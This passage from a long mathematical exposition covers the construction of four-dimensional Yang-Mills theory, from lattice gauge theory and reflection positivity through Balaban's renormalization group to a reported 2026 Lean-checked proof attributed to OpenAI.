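where φ runs from 0 to π. The result is 0.24 for g² = 4, 0.66 for g² = 1 and 0.91 for g² = 1/4. At strong coupling the matrix wanders over the whole group, and at weak coupling it stays near the identity.

A gauge transformation assigns a group element h(x) to each site independently and replaces each U(x, y) with h(x)U(x, y)h(y)⁻¹. In the product around a plaquette, the factors at three of the corners cancel, which leaves h(x₁)U_p h(x₁)⁻¹. This has the same trace as U_p, so the action does not change. The Haar measure does not change either, because each link matrix is only multiplied by fixed group elements. Gauge symmetry is therefore exact at every lattice spacing and does not need to be restored in the limit.

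In the continuum, physicists must fix a gauge because the integral over equivalent potentials is infinite. On the lattice, the equivalent configurations at each site have total volume 1, so the integral stays finite. An observable that depends on the gauge averages out. For example, the matrix on a single SU(N) link has average zero, because multiplying it by a random h(x) spreads it evenly over the group. Lin's notes show that one can still fix a gauge by setting the matrices to 1 on any collection of links that contains no closed loop, without affecting the average of any gauge-invariant observable. In the box above, the largest such collection has L⁴ − 1 links, about a quarter of the total.

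These facts are elementary enough that computers have already checked them. In *lgt*, a library of Lean proofs, Douglas and Rajasekaran (2026) define the Wilson action and the lattice measure, and prove gauge invariance and the positivity of Z.

### Reflection positivity at every spacing

Many ways of smoothing a field at short distances destroy reflection positivity, because they mix times on the two sides of the reflection plane. Wilson's action preserves it, and Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler published the proof in 1978. Jaffe and Janssens (2016) give a short proof of their own in *Reflection Positive Doubles*, where they remark that Wilson chose the action for its gauge invariance and classical limit, and that it is reflection positive "by a miracle".

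The mirror lies halfway between two layers of sites, so some links cross it. We split each of these links at its midpoint and write its matrix as a product of two independent Haar-distributed matrices, one for each half. The product is also Haar-distributed, so this changes no average, and every matrix now belongs to one side of the mirror.

The plaquettes at positive times contribute a part S₊ to the action, and their mirror images contribute θS₊. The remaining plaquettes straddle the mirror. For one of these, let M be the product of matrices along its positive half, from one midpoint to the other, and let M′ be the same product along the mirror image of that path. To go around the plaquette, follow the positive half and return along its mirror image. Therefore

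Tr U_p = Tr(M M′⁻¹) = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ M̄′ᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ θ(Mᵢⱼ)·Mᵢⱼ.

The second step holds because the inverse of a unitary matrix is its conjugate transpose, and the third because θ reflects an observable and takes its complex conjugate.

These plaquettes enter the weight through exp((2/g²) Σ Re Tr U_p). If one expands this exponential as a power series, every term is a positive number times a product θC·C, where C depends only on matrices at positive times. So for any observable A at positive times, ⟨θA·A⟩ is a sum of positive multiples of

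∫ θ(A C exp(−S₊)) · (A C exp(−S₊)) ∏ dU = |∫ A C exp(−S₊) ∏ dU|² ≥ 0.

The integral splits into two factors because the two sides share no variables. The proof's only condition on the coupling is that 2/g² be positive, so it works for every g. Osterwalder and Seiler fixed the gauge on the links that cross the mirror, so they obtained the result only for gauge-invariant observables. Jaffe and Janssens obtain it for all observables.

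The inequality passes to the continuum limit, which is its most important property for the continuum theory. If ⟨θA·A⟩ is non-negative at every spacing and the averages converge, their limit is non-negative too. The subtractions and rescalings that continuum fields need do not affect this argument, as long as they turn an observable at positive times into another observable at positive times.

Of the other axioms, symmetry under permutations is automatic, as it is for any average over a probability measure. Regularity is easy at a fixed spacing because bounded observables have bounded averages, but the continuum limit requires bounds that do not worsen as the spacing a shrinks. Clustering is known at strong coupling, and Douglas and Rajasekaran's library contains a proof that correlations between plaquettes decay exponentially in that regime.

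### The symmetries that a lattice breaks

The lattice theory is not Euclidean covariant, because the only translations that map the grid to itself are those by whole numbers of steps, and the only rotations are the 192 that permute the axes and reverse some of them. Wilson noted in *Confinement of quarks* that his theory has no Euclidean invariance in the limit of strong coupling. In that limit, the energy of the field between two heavy quarks is proportional to the number of links needed to join them. The energy is therefore √2 times as large for quarks at opposite corners of a grid-aligned square as for quarks the same distance apart along an axis.

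Translation symmetry is easier to recover than rotation symmetry. As a shrinks, shifts by whole numbers of lattice steps come arbitrarily close to any shift, so if the correlation functions converge to a continuous limit, that limit is invariant under all translations. This argument fails for rotations because the grid has the same 192 rotations however fine it is, and none of them is close to a rotation by 10 degrees. Physicists expect the grid's preferred directions to lose their influence at distances much greater than a, but a proof must show this.

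### Why the coupling must change with the spacing

The Wilson action contains only matrices and the number g, not the lattice spacing a, so a calculation on the lattice gives lengths in steps rather than metres. Suppose that correlations between plaquettes n steps apart fall off like exp(−n/ξ) for large n. The correlation length ξ depends only on g. In physical units it is ξa, and 1/(ξa) is the mass of the lightest particle, called a glueball.

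If g stays fixed while a shrinks, ξ also stays fixed. A correlation length of five lattice steps is then a physical length of 5a, which goes to zero, so in the limit there are no correlations across any positive physical distance. To keep ξa fixed, one must move g towards a value at which ξ becomes infinite. Chatterjee explains that physicists take a continuum limit to mean that such a critical value exists, and that they place it at g = 0 for non-commuting groups in four dimensions. Any other physical length can be held fixed instead, such as the distance r at which the force between two heavy quarks is 1/r² in natural units, so the argument does not require a mass gap.

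Asymptotic freedom gives the rate. Fluctuations of the field at all wavelengths between a and r affect the strength of the interaction at a distance r. Making the lattice finer adds fluctuations at shorter wavelengths, so g must change if the physics at r is to stay the same. In electrodynamics, fluctuating pairs of charges screen a charge, so it looks weaker from further away. Gluons also screen, because they carry charge themselves, but their spin has an opposite effect that is twelve times as large. The interaction therefore grows with distance, and a finer lattice needs a smaller g. To the lowest order in g, called one loop because of the diagrams that physicists use to calculate it,

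d(1/g²)/d ln(1/a) = 2b₀, with b₀ = 11N/(48π²)

for the group SU(N). The 11 is what remains of 12 after the screening takes away 1. The solution is

1/g²(a) = 2b₀ ln(1/(aΛ)).

The constant Λ is an inverse length that the equation does not determine. It sets the scale of the theory, so a physical unit of length replaces the dimensionless coupling.

For SU(3), b₀ is about 0.0697. People who run simulations usually quote 6/g², and halving the spacing raises this number by

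6 × 2b₀ × ln 2 ≈ 0.58.

Each halving of a increases 6/g² by the same amount. Raising 6/g² from 6 to 12, which cuts g² from 1 to 1/2, takes slightly more than ten halvings, or a reduction of a by a factor of about 1,300. A box of fixed physical size then has about three trillion times as many sites.

The logarithm is purely a quantum effect. In the classical calculation in four dimensions, the powers of a cancel and g can stay fixed. The limit g(a) → 0 does not mean that the limiting theory is free, because g(a) describes the interaction at distance a. Fluctuations at scales between a and r increase the coupling to a fixed strength at distance r.

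The one-loop formula is accurate only when g is small. It comes from an expansion in powers of g, and physicists began using the formula before anyone had bounded the expansion's error. Chatterjee wrote in 2018 that physicists generally believed 1/g² grows logarithmically, though some doubted it, and that the question was mathematically open.

### Why a simulation is not a proof

The integral has tens of millions of variables, too many to evaluate directly. Computers instead generate a random sample of configurations, each with probability proportional to exp(−S), and average the observable over the sample. With n independent configurations, the statistical error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Physicists repeat this for several values of g, work out the lattice spacing a that corresponds to each, and extrapolate to a = 0. Chatterjee calls the resulting predictions of particle masses very accurate,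 and Jaffe and Witten wrote that simulations gave "strong encouragement" that the theory of the strong force has the properties physicists ascribe to it.

More computing power would reduce the statistical error, but a simulation covers only a few spacings, and a limit depends on what happens at all sufficiently small ones. Suppose that a quantity behaved like 1 + 0.01 ln ln(1/(aΛ)). Between aΛ = 1/50 and aΛ = 1/200 it would grow by 0.3 percent. With errors of half a percent it would look constant, and an extrapolation would give a plausible value, although the quantity has no limit. Such slow drifts are a concern in a theory whose coupling changes with the logarithm of the spacing. Physicists have good theoretical reasons to expect that they do not prevent the limit from existing here, but those reasons come from the expansion in powers of g.

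The behaviour of a lattice theory can also change qualitatively as g decreases. The lattice theory with group U(1), as in electromagnetism, confines charges at strong coupling, as every lattice gauge theory does. Electromagnetism itself does not confine charges, and in 1980 Alan Guth showed that in four dimensions the lattice theory also stops confining them at weak coupling. Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer later gave a fully rigorous proof. Simulations of SU(3) show no such change over the range of g they cover, but the continuum limit lies beyond that range.

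Wilson loops are bounded, and every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence, so the average of a given loop always converges along some sequence of shrinking lattice spacings. This convergence alone would not be enough, because the limit may be zero. If we divide out the loop's exponential decay to prevent this, the bound no longer applies and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

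A proof therefore needs estimates that hold at all spacings simultaneously. Let ⟨O⟩ₖ be the average of a suitably rescaled observable after k halvings of the spacing. If one can show that

|⟨O⟩ₖ₊₁ − ⟨O⟩ₖ| ≤ C/2ᵏ

for every k, with the same constant C, then the remaining changes after step k add up to at most 2C/2ᵏ, and the averages must converge. A simulation can estimate the first few of these differences for a few observables. The existence of the theory requires a bound on all of them, for every correlation function. Douglas and colleagues have now checked a construction that reaches the continuum. The standard tool for such estimates is the renormalization group, which relates the theory at one spacing to the theory at the next.

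## Removing the lattice with the renormalization group

A very fine lattice has far more variables than are needed to make predictions at a fixed physical distance. The renormalization group removes the extra variables in stages. Each stage integrates over the fluctuations at the shortest remaining distances and rewrites the theory on a lattice whose spacing is L times larger, where L is a fixed whole number such as 2 or 3. If the original spacing is 1/L^N in some physical unit, then N stages produce a theory on a lattice of spacing 1. To establish the continuum limit, a proof must show that these theories, all on the same lattice, converge as N grows.

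The mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban carried out much of this programme for Yang-Mills theory in the 1980s. OpenAI's proof builds in part on his work, as Bringmann, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation*.

### One step of the renormalization group

For a scalar field, the averaging is simple. Dimock (2011), in *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban I. Small Fields*, divides the lattice into cubes with L sites along each side and replaces the values in each cube with their mean. The means form a field on a lattice with L times the original spacing.

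Link matrices cannot be averaged directly. A gauge transformation replaces U(x, x′) with h(x)U(x, x′)h(x′)⁻¹, so matrices on different links change by unrelated factors, and their mean is not a gauge field. Averaging over paths that share both endpoints solves this problem. Let y and y′ be the centres of two neighbouring blocks, L steps apart. For each site x in the first block, take the path that goes from y to x, then L steps across to the matching site in the second block, then back to y′. Let P_x be the product of the matrices along this path. Every P_x changes by the same factors, to h(y)P_x h(y′)⁻¹.

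The mean of several matrices from the group usually lies outside the group. In SU(2), for example, the mean of 1 and −1 is zero. One can avoid this by averaging logarithms. Let P be the product along the straight path from y to y′, and define

V(y, y′) = exp( L⁻⁴ Σ_x ln(P_x P⁻¹) ) P.

The product P_x P⁻¹ belongs to a closed loop that starts and ends at y, so a gauge transformation h changes it to h(y)P_x P⁻¹h(y)⁻¹. Its logarithm changes in the same way, and so does the exponential of the mean logarithm. After multiplication by P, V(y, y′) therefore changes to h(y)V(y, y′)h(y′)⁻¹, as a link matrix on the coarse lattice should. The formula works when the products around the loops are close to the identity, because their logarithms are then unambiguous. Bringmann and colleagues describe Balaban's averaging as also local and gauge covariant, meaning that each coarse link depends only on nearby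 fine links and changes correctly under gauge transformations.

The next operation is to integrate over every fine configuration U that has the given averages V:

exp(−S₁(V)) = ∫ δ(V, Ū) exp(−S₀(U)) ∏ dU,

where Ū stands for the averages of U, and δ(V, Ū) discards all configurations for which Ū differs from V. Integrating both sides over V gives back the original Z, so the step preserves the total.

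This integral is much easier than the original one. A wave much longer than a block would change the block averages, so with V fixed, only fluctuations with wavelengths up to about L steps remain. Their correlations fall off exponentially over a few blocks, even if the full theory has correlations over much longer distances. The new action S₁ is therefore nearly local, because its terms that couple distant links are exponentially small.

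Finally, one measures lengths in units of the new spacing, so that the coarse lattice looks like the original one with fewer sites. The new action has the form

S₁(V) = E + (2/g₁²) Σ_p Re Tr(1 − V_p) + R₁(V).

The constant E cancels from every average. The second term is Wilson's action with a new coupling,

1/g₁² = 1/g₀² − 2b₀ ln L + O(g₀²),

which is the asymptotic-freedom formula applied to a larger spacing. The remainder R₁ contains everything else that the integral produces, such as larger loops and products of several plaquettes.

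Counting powers of length gives reason to hope the remainder can be controlled. For a smooth field in four dimensions, rescaling leaves the coefficient of Tr F² unchanged, because F² shrinks by a factor of L⁴ while each block contains L⁴ fine cells. The coefficient of a term with two more derivatives shrinks by a factor of L² at each step. The Yang-Mills action is the only gauge-invariant term without extra derivatives that respects all the grid's symmetries, including reflections. Terms that favour the grid's axes first appear with two more derivatives, so the influence of the original grid shrinks by a factor of roughly L² per step. This is the main reason to expect rotation symmetry in the limit.

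Physicists often keep only the coupling and drop R₁. Balaban, Imbrie and Jaffe argued in *Exact Renormalization Group for Gauge Theories* that a thorough understanding of short distances has to go beyond describing each scale by a few couplings. Including R₁ makes the formula for S₁ exact, but a proof must then bound the remainder at every step.

### Why first-order corrections are dangerous

An error that is negligible in one step may not be negligible after N steps. Suppose that we choose the coupling on the finest lattice so that the coupling on the last lattice has a fixed value g_N. When n steps are still to come, the one-loop formula gives

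1/g² = 1/g_N² + 2b₀ n ln L.

For large n, g² is therefore proportional to 1/n. For SU(3) and L = 2 it is about 10.4/n.

To see the consequences, set g² equal to 1/n. If each step changes some quantity by g², the total change over N steps is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58.

This is about 7.5 for a thousand steps and 14.4 for a million, and it has no upper bound. If each step instead changes the quantity by g⁴, the total is

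1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

A finer lattice adds steps at the beginning, where n is large and the coupling is weakest. In the second sum, all the steps with n > 1,000 together contribute less than 0.001, so once a lattice is a thousand steps from the final one, refining it further changes the result by less than that. This is enough for convergence, although it is much slower than in the earlier example, where errors halved at each step.

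First-order corrections do the same damage when they multiply. Suppose that a local field such as Tr F² picks up a factor 1 + γg² at each step. For γ = 1 the product is

(1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3)…(1 + 1/N) = N + 1,

whereas with 1/n² in place of 1/n it tends to about 3.68. For other values of γ the product grows like N^γ. Dividing the field by N^γ removes the growth, but only if γ is exactly right. An error of 0.01 leaves a factor N^0.01, which amounts to 7 percent after a thousand steps and still goes to infinity. Since N is proportional to the logarithm of 1/a, ln N is a logarithm of a logarithm, the kind of drift that a simulation cannot distinguish from a constant.

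A proof must therefore account for the first-order terms exactly, and cancel them by adjusting the bare coupling (the coupling on the finest lattice) or the normalisation of the observables. For terms of second order and higher, it is enough to prove an upper bound that holds at every step with the same constant. The coupling itself needs one more exact term, because 1/g² already changes by a constant when g is zero:

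1/g² decreases by 2b₀ ln L + b′g² + O(g⁴) per step.

The first term adds up to a multiple of N and the second to a multiple of ln N, while the rest have a finite sum.

One can define a correction exactly without calculating it explicitly, as whatever starting value makes the sequence of steps end at the desired place, and then prove that such a value exists. Dimock does this for a scalar field by treating the steps as a dynamical system, which avoids perturbation theory.

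### Balaban's background fields

*The leading term of the Yang-Mills free energy* lists fourteen papers in which Balaban applied these ideas to Yang-Mills theory between 1983 and 1989, first in three dimensions and then in four. He worked on a torus, a box with opposite faces joined. Dimock's exposition applies the same method to a much simpler model, a scalar field in three dimensions with a φ⁴ term in its action.

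The method begins by finding the smoothest fine field with the given block averages. For example, suppose a ring of six sites is divided into two blocks of three, with averages 1 and −1, and the action is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. A field that equals 1 on the first block and −1 on the second has two jumps of size 2, so its action is 8. The smoothest field, which minimizes the action, has the values 9/11, 15/11, 9/11 on the first block and their negatives on the second. Its action is 72/11, or about 6.5. For general averages u and v, the minimum action is (18/11)(u − v)².

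This minimizer is the background field. Any other field with the same averages is the background field plus a fluctuation Z that averages to zero on each block. The action is the sum of the background field's action and the action of Z, with no cross term, because first-order changes in the action vanish at a minimum. The integral over Z does not depend on u or v, so the new action is exactly (18/11)(u − v)² plus a constant.

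For electromagnetism, *Multiscale block averaging for QED in d=3* (2017) minimizes the sum of squares of the field strength while holding the averages of the potential fixed. The minimizer is unique once the gauge is fixed. Its values in a region depend only on the averages in a neighbourhood of that region, which keeps the new action nearly local.

In Yang-Mills theory the equations for the minimizer are nonlinear, and the splitting is no longer exact. If one writes each fine link as exp(gZ) times the background link, the action becomes

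S(U) = S + ½⟨Z, KZ⟩ + g(cubic terms in Z) + g²(quartic terms) + …

Here K is a linear operator that depends on the background field. The first term is of order 1/g² and gives the classical part of the new action. The quadratic term gives a Gaussian integral, whose dependence on the background field shifts 1/g² by 2b₀ ln L. The cubic term averages to zero by itself, so the next corrections are of order g².

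Gauge transformations of the fine links that leave the coarse links alone do not change the action, so ⟨Z, KZ⟩ vanishes for the corresponding Z and the Gaussian integral over those directions diverges. The full integral over the group does not have this problem. One must therefore fix a gauge at every step of the Gaussian approximation. *Nonperturbative renormalization of scalar QED in d=3* (2015) inserts a gauge-fixing function inside the blocks, so that repeated steps build up a hierarchy of gauge conditions. In Balaban's work, according to Jaffe and Witten, the choice of gauge varies with both place and scale, starting with gauges in which the field is locally smooth and moving towards ones suited to large distances.

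### Small and large fields

The expansion in powers of g fails if Z is as large as 1/g, because the cubic and quartic terms are then as large as the quadratic one. Such fields are rare at weak coupling, and one can estimate how rare. For SU(2), a plaquette whose matrix has eigenvalues exp(±iφ) contributes (4/g²)(1 − cos φ) to the action, or about 2φ²/g² for small φ. Typical values of φ are therefore of order g. Call the field large when φ exceeds g ln(1/g²). At that threshold the weight is about

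exp(−2 ln²(1/g²)),

which goes to zero faster than any power of g. For g² = 0.01 the threshold is φ ≈ 0.46 and the weight is around 10⁻¹⁸.

A proof must still account for large fields. If the final coupling is about 1, a lattice with g² = 0.01 has a spacing about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ times smaller than the final one. In four dimensions, that gives about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ sites per unit volume, so large fields almost certainly occur somewhere on the lattice. Assuming that the field is small everywhere would exclude nearly every configuration.

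Balaban instead divides the lattice into regions where the field is small and regions where it is large, and divides it anew after each step. The integral becomes a sum over all possible divisions. In the small-field regions he uses background fields and the expansion in g. Dimock explains that a crude treatment is enough in the large-field regions because the action makes their contribution small. The number of connected regions of m blocks that contain a given block grows no faster than K^m for some constant K. If each block in a large-field region contributes a factor ε, the sum over regions is at most a geometric series in Kε, which converges when ε is small enough.

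The same estimate has to hold at every later step, after the earlier steps have replaced Wilson's action with a complicated one. *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban II. Large fields* (2012) sets up the combined expansion for the scalar model, and Dimock's *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban III. Convergence* (2013) proves that it converges.

### The ultraviolet stability bound

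The expansion leads to a bound on the integral Z. Let Z₀ be the same integral for a field without interaction. For the scalar model, Dimock's theorem is that

exp(−c·Vol) ≤ Z/Z₀ ≤ exp(c·Vol),

where Vol is the physical volume of the box and the constant c depends neither on the volume nor on the lattice spacing. This is ultraviolet stability, "ultraviolet" being the physicists' word for short distances. A crude estimate gives a similar bound with the number of lattice sites in place of the volume, but that number goes to infinity as the spacing shrinks. To get the volume, one has to identify the contribution of each scale and show that what remains after all of them is finite.

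James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe had proved the upper bound for this model long before, and Dimock presents the three papers as an illustration of Balaban's method rather than a new result. The model also lacks the main difficulty of the four-dimensional problem, because its coupling needs no renormalization. When n steps remain, the coupling on the rescaled lattice is λ/Lⁿ, with λ fixed. Even the first powers of this coupling have a finite sum over all the steps, so corrections that grow like ln N never arise. Dimock's papers are therefore a good guide to background fields and large-field regions, but not to how asymptotic freedom enters.

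For Yang-Mills theory, Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor (1992), in *Construction of YM4 with an infrared cutoff*, summarise the result as a bound on the action: if one starts from finer and finer lattices and applies the corresponding number of steps, the action on the final unit lattice remains bounded. Jaffe and Witten call the extension to four dimensions "a qualitative break-through". This extension includes an analysis of asymptotic freedom to control the coupling and quantitative estimates of the effects of large fields.

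Specialists describe the four-dimensional result in different ways. *The leading term of the Yang-Mills free energy* credits Balaban with establishing ultraviolet stability in both three and four dimensions. Bringmann and colleagues write that he proved it in three and "made progress" towards it in four. nLab's *Tadeusz Bałaban* describes the four-dimensional proof as one for small fields, which fits the 1987 and 1988 papers it lists. That label is too narrow for the whole programme, because Balaban treated large fields in two more papers in 1989. Bringmann and colleagues also cite those two papers, but do not explain their more cautious wording.

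### From a bounded action to correlation functions

The bound in four dimensions is not enough to give the continuum theory, because it guarantees convergence only along some subsequence, as with the bounded Wilson loops on the lattice. The sequence sin(ln N), for example, stays between −1 and 1, and its consecutive terms differ by less than 1/N, but it never converges. Magnen and colleagues expected Balaban's result to give a limit along a subsequence for gauge-invariant observables such as smoothed Wilson loops, but noted that different subsequences might have different limits.

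In a footnote to the Clay problem, Jaffe and Witten say they do not accept a limit shown to exist only by such a compactness argument, unless the proof also establishes the limit's properties, such as satisfying the axioms.

The other gap is that the bound controls only Z, which contains no observables. A Wilson loop on the finest lattice depends on individual fine links, and the first step integrates over those links. A proof must therefore follow the loop through all N steps, replacing it each time with an observable on the coarser lattice that has its own corrections and remainder. Any first-order corrections to its normalisation would grow with N, as in the example with N^γ. Jaffe and Witten say that Balaban's results still needed to be extended to averages of gauge-invariant functions.

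One could instead look only at observables on the final unit lattice, which Balaban's action does describe. But the links there result from repeated averaging, and how they relate to a continuum field is not obvious. Bringmann and colleagues point out that this relation is unclear even in two-dimensional Yang-Mills theory, where a good continuum theory exists.

### Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor's construction

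Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor began with the observables instead. Their 1993 paper constructs correlation functions of the potential A itself, for the group SU(2) in a box of fixed size. The box acts as an infrared cutoff because it excludes long wavelengths. Since A is not gauge invariant, they had to choose a gauge from the start.

They also replaced the lattice with a momentum cutoff, which removes waves shorter than a given length from a field in the continuum. Such a cutoff breaks gauge symmetry. They compensated by adding terms to the action, called counterterms, and needed only multiples of A² and A⁴, because the effects of all others vanish as the cutoff is removed. In a shorter account, Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor (1992), in *Rigorous results on the ultraviolet limit of non-Abelian gauge theories*, explain that a first-order calculation of the A⁴ term is enough,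 since asymptotic freedom makes the further contributions "logarithmically irrelevant". This is the distinction between the sums of 1/n and 1/n². Their bare coupling has the form derived earlier,

1/g² = −β₂ρ ln M + (β₃/β₂) ln ρ + C,

where ρ is the number of scales, M is the ratio between neighbouring scales, and β₂ < 0 and β₃ are the first two coefficients from perturbation theory. A large constant C should make the final coupling small.

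For some shapes of the cutoff, the A⁴ term also limits A to a size of about 1/g, because it has the sign that suppresses large fields. (Here A is normalised so that a link matrix is exp(gA), up to the lattice spacing.) The lattice imposes the same limit automatically because the group is compact. But a field of size 1/g is still too large for an expansion in g, so they needed to show that fields of that size are improbable.

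Magnen and colleagues could not remove the cutoff in the gauges that are best for calculation, such as the Landau gauge, which requires Σ_μ ∂_μA_μ = 0. Vladimir Gribov discovered that some sets of equivalent potentials contain several solutions of this equation. The usual formula for the integral also includes a determinant that can become negative when the field is large, so the formula no longer defines a probability measure. Magnen and colleagues traced their failure to a lack of positivity related to this problem.

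They therefore used the axial gauge, A₀ = 0, in which the determinant is a constant and these extra solutions do not occur. The action becomes

½⟨A, p₀²A⟩ + ½F²_sp,

where p₀ is the frequency in the time direction and F²_sp contains only the spatial components of the field strength. Neither part can be negative. The first does not restrain fields that vary slowly in time, but a stabilising term of the form g²p² does so weakly. With both terms, the mean square of A at momentum of order 1 is roughly

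∫ dp₀ / (p₀² + g²) = π/g,

so A is typically of order g^(−1/2) rather than 1/g. The self-interaction enters the field strength through gA, which is then of order g^(1/2) and small.

From here the method resembles Balaban's. It divides space and momentum into cells and separates cells with large fields from cells with small ones. Where the field is small, the method switches to a gauge suited to perturbation theory. Some couplings between short waves and large, slowly varying fields are too strong to treat as corrections, so the method absorbs them by replacing ordinary derivatives with covariant derivatives, which include the large field as a background. This changes the Gaussian integral over the short waves by a determinant that depends on the background. A main point of the paper is that, for suitable cutoffs, the determinant and the counterterms together suppress large backgrounds rather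 than favour them.

Their main theorem is that the resulting correlation functions satisfy the Slavnov identities, the form that symmetry under small gauge transformations takes after gauge fixing. This is good evidence that the counterterms restored the symmetry that the cutoff broke.

They acknowledged that much was missing. They did not construct gauge-invariant observables, though they thought their methods could handle the necessary subtractions. Their correlation functions are not rotation invariant, because the axial gauge singles out the time direction. They did not prove reflection positivity, but proposed to get it by starting from a lattice, where it is known, and applying their momentum cutoffs at much longer distances. They left out fields with non-trivial topology. They did not remove the box, because the coupling would then become large. The paper is also in part a detailed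 outline, since they wrote that they did not give the convergence proofs in full detail.

### The difficulty of checking the proofs

In the same paper, Magnen and colleagues described Balaban's work as very impressive but not easily accessible, partly because the lattice causes many technical complications and partly because the results are spread over many publications. As a result, they wrote, "to check the consistency of all the arguments is very difficult".

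They had not taken their technical tools from Balaban, but they had met similar difficulties and often found similar solutions, which they wrote "reinforce[s] our belief that his solutions are correct". This agreement supports the strategy more than the details, since two groups can agree on how to overcome an obstacle even if one of them has made an error in an estimate. They also reported a discrepancy they could not resolve. The axial gauge had forced them to use cells elongated in time, which seemed unavoidable to them, but they did not see this emphasised in Balaban's papers. They admitted that their own construction was "still very complicated and technical".

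Dimock said others had been slow to adopt the method because Balaban's papers were long, and he wrote the expositions to show that the basic strategy is "fairly straightforward". The expositions make the method much easier to learn, but they treat a scalar field in three dimensions, so they do not check the four-dimensional gauge theory estimates. When Jaffe and Witten described the Clay problem, they saw "ample indication" that known methods could be extended to construct Yang-Mills theory on a four-dimensional torus. They added that this would presumably require revisiting the known results at a deep level and simplifying the methods as well as extending them.

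## How the 2026 proof builds the continuum theory

OpenAI's proof starts with gauge fields, without matter, on a grid of tiny cells, then shrinks the cells to reach continuous spacetime. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, reports that earlier attempts ran into serious trouble at this last step, and that the shepherding committee thinks the new construction completes it for pure Yang-Mills theory.

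Few people can yet explain the details. The committee checked the theorem statements, their dependencies and the code. But Antipov wrote on 12 November that even experienced physicists had not worked through all the reasoning, because it is so long and complex. They had used OpenAI's Astra model to help study the code, and acknowledged that their understanding was incomplete. Lean checks the logic independently, so any mistakes by Astra cannot invalidate the proof, but they could mislead people about why it works.

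Every proof that starts from a lattice must cover the required gauge groups, fix an action and a box, and choose a coupling for each lattice spacing. It must then prove bounds that hold uniformly across all spacings, track some observables throughout, and extract a limit. The methods and simplified models below are standard ways to meet these requirements, but OpenAI's proof may use others.

### The gauge groups

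The Clay problem asks for a theory for every compact simple group. Apart from minor variants, these groups are the infinite families SU(N), SO(N) and Sp(N) and five exceptional groups, the largest of which, E₈, has 248 dimensions. Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor attempted a construction for SU(2), but a construction for that group alone would leave the problem open for nearly all the others. Nobody can treat infinitely many groups one by one, so a general proof may use only properties that they all share.

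Compactness is one of these, because it makes every lattice integral finite. Asymptotic freedom is another. For a general group the one-loop constant is

b₀ = 11C/(48π²),

where C measures how strongly the gluons carry the charge to which they respond. C is N for SU(N), N − 2 for SO(N) with N at least 5, and 30 for E₈. It comes from the commutators of the group, so it is positive for every group on the list and zero for U(1). The coupling of E₈ therefore changes ten times as fast with distance as that of SU(3), but in the same direction.

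The general case is much less difficult than it sounds, because the constants in the estimates may depend on the group G. The problem requires a theory for each G, but not one bound that covers all of them.

The trace in the action must come from matrices that distinguish all the elements of the group, and every compact group has such a set of matrices. For example, each matrix in SU(2) corresponds to a rotation in three dimensions, but these rotations don't distinguish 1 from −1, which both correspond to no rotation. If an SU(2) action used the trace of the rotation, a plaquette with U_p = −1 would add nothing to it. A lattice full of such plaquettes would then have the smallest possible action, although its field is far from smooth.

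### The box and the starting action

Working in a box keeps the number of variables finite, and making the box small also keeps the coupling small. For SU(3), the one-loop formula gives g² = 1 at a distance about 1,300 times shorter than 1/Λ. In a box of that size, g² is at most 1 at every scale, so expansions in g can be useful. Taking the box size to infinity is a separate limit, and Antipov notes that OpenAI's result does not show that this limit is unique.

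Joining the opposite faces of the box gives the action a continuous family of inequivalent minima. For SU(2), suppose every link in the direction μ has the same diagonal matrix, with entries exp(iθ_μ) and exp(−iθ_μ). These matrices all commute, so every plaquette equals 1 and the action is zero. But the field is not equivalent to the trivial one, because a Wilson loop that winds once around a box with M sites a side has the trace 2cos(Mθ_μ), which depends on the angle. The four angles θ_μ are coordinates on the family of minima. A Gaussian approximation around one of these minima diverges because the action stays constant as the angles vary.

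The renormalization group can avoid this problem. Each step holds the block averages fixed, and moving along the valley changes those averages, so only the last integral includes the directions along the valley. If the last lattice has eight sites on each side, that integral runs over 16,384 link matrices, however fine the original lattice was. It is an ordinary integral over a bounded space, so it needs no Gaussian approximation.

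The choice among Wilson's action and its alternatives should not affect the continuum theory, and a simple model shows why. Let x stand for 1/g², and let a single number r represent everything in the action apart from the coupling. Suppose that one renormalization step changes them to

x′ = x − β − r and r′ = r/2,

where β is a constant that plays the part of 2b₀ ln L. Compare a starting action that has r = 0 with one that has r = ε. After k steps, the second action has r = ε/2ᵏ, and along the way it has lowered x by an additional

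ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᵏ⁻¹) = 2ε(1 − 1/2ᵏ).

One can cancel this by starting the second action with x higher by the same amount. The two final couplings then agree exactly and the remainders differ by only ε/2ᵏ, so the choice of action has almost no effect beyond shifting the bare coupling.

The same shift occurs in practice. Lattice physicists and collider physicists define the scale Λ by different conventions. For SU(3), the value from Wilson's action is about 29 times smaller than the usual continuum value, though both values describe the same theory. In a real proof, r is a function of all the links instead of a single number, and each step adds new terms to it. The proof must show that the shrinking outweighs the added terms.

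### Choosing the coupling at each spacing

The one-loop formula for the coupling is too crude to define the limit. Write y for ln(1/(aΛ)). To the next order,

1/g² = 2b₀y + (b₁/b₀) ln y + constant,

where b₁ is the two-loop coefficient, and b₁/b₀ is about 0.059 for SU(3). Someone who drops the second term will make the bare coupling slightly too strong. Since 1/g² changes by 2b₀, or about 0.139, whenever lengths change by a factor of e, the error rescales all physical lengths by

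exp(−0.059 ln y / 0.139) ≈ y^(−0.42).

Every length shrinks by a factor of about 7 as y rises from 10 to 1,000, and shrinks to zero as the spacing goes to zero. A correction that looks tiny at any one spacing would therefore destroy the continuum theory.

Terms beyond the second go to zero with g, so they do not cause this problem. A formula with the first two terms would be enough if one could prove that it describes the full lattice theory and not only its expansion. A proof can avoid that question by fixing the value that 1/g² should have after k steps and then finding a starting value that leads to it. If 1/g² starts too low, it falls below the target before the last step, and if it starts high enough, it ends above the target. Because the final value depends continuously on the starting value, some starting value in between reaches the target exactly.

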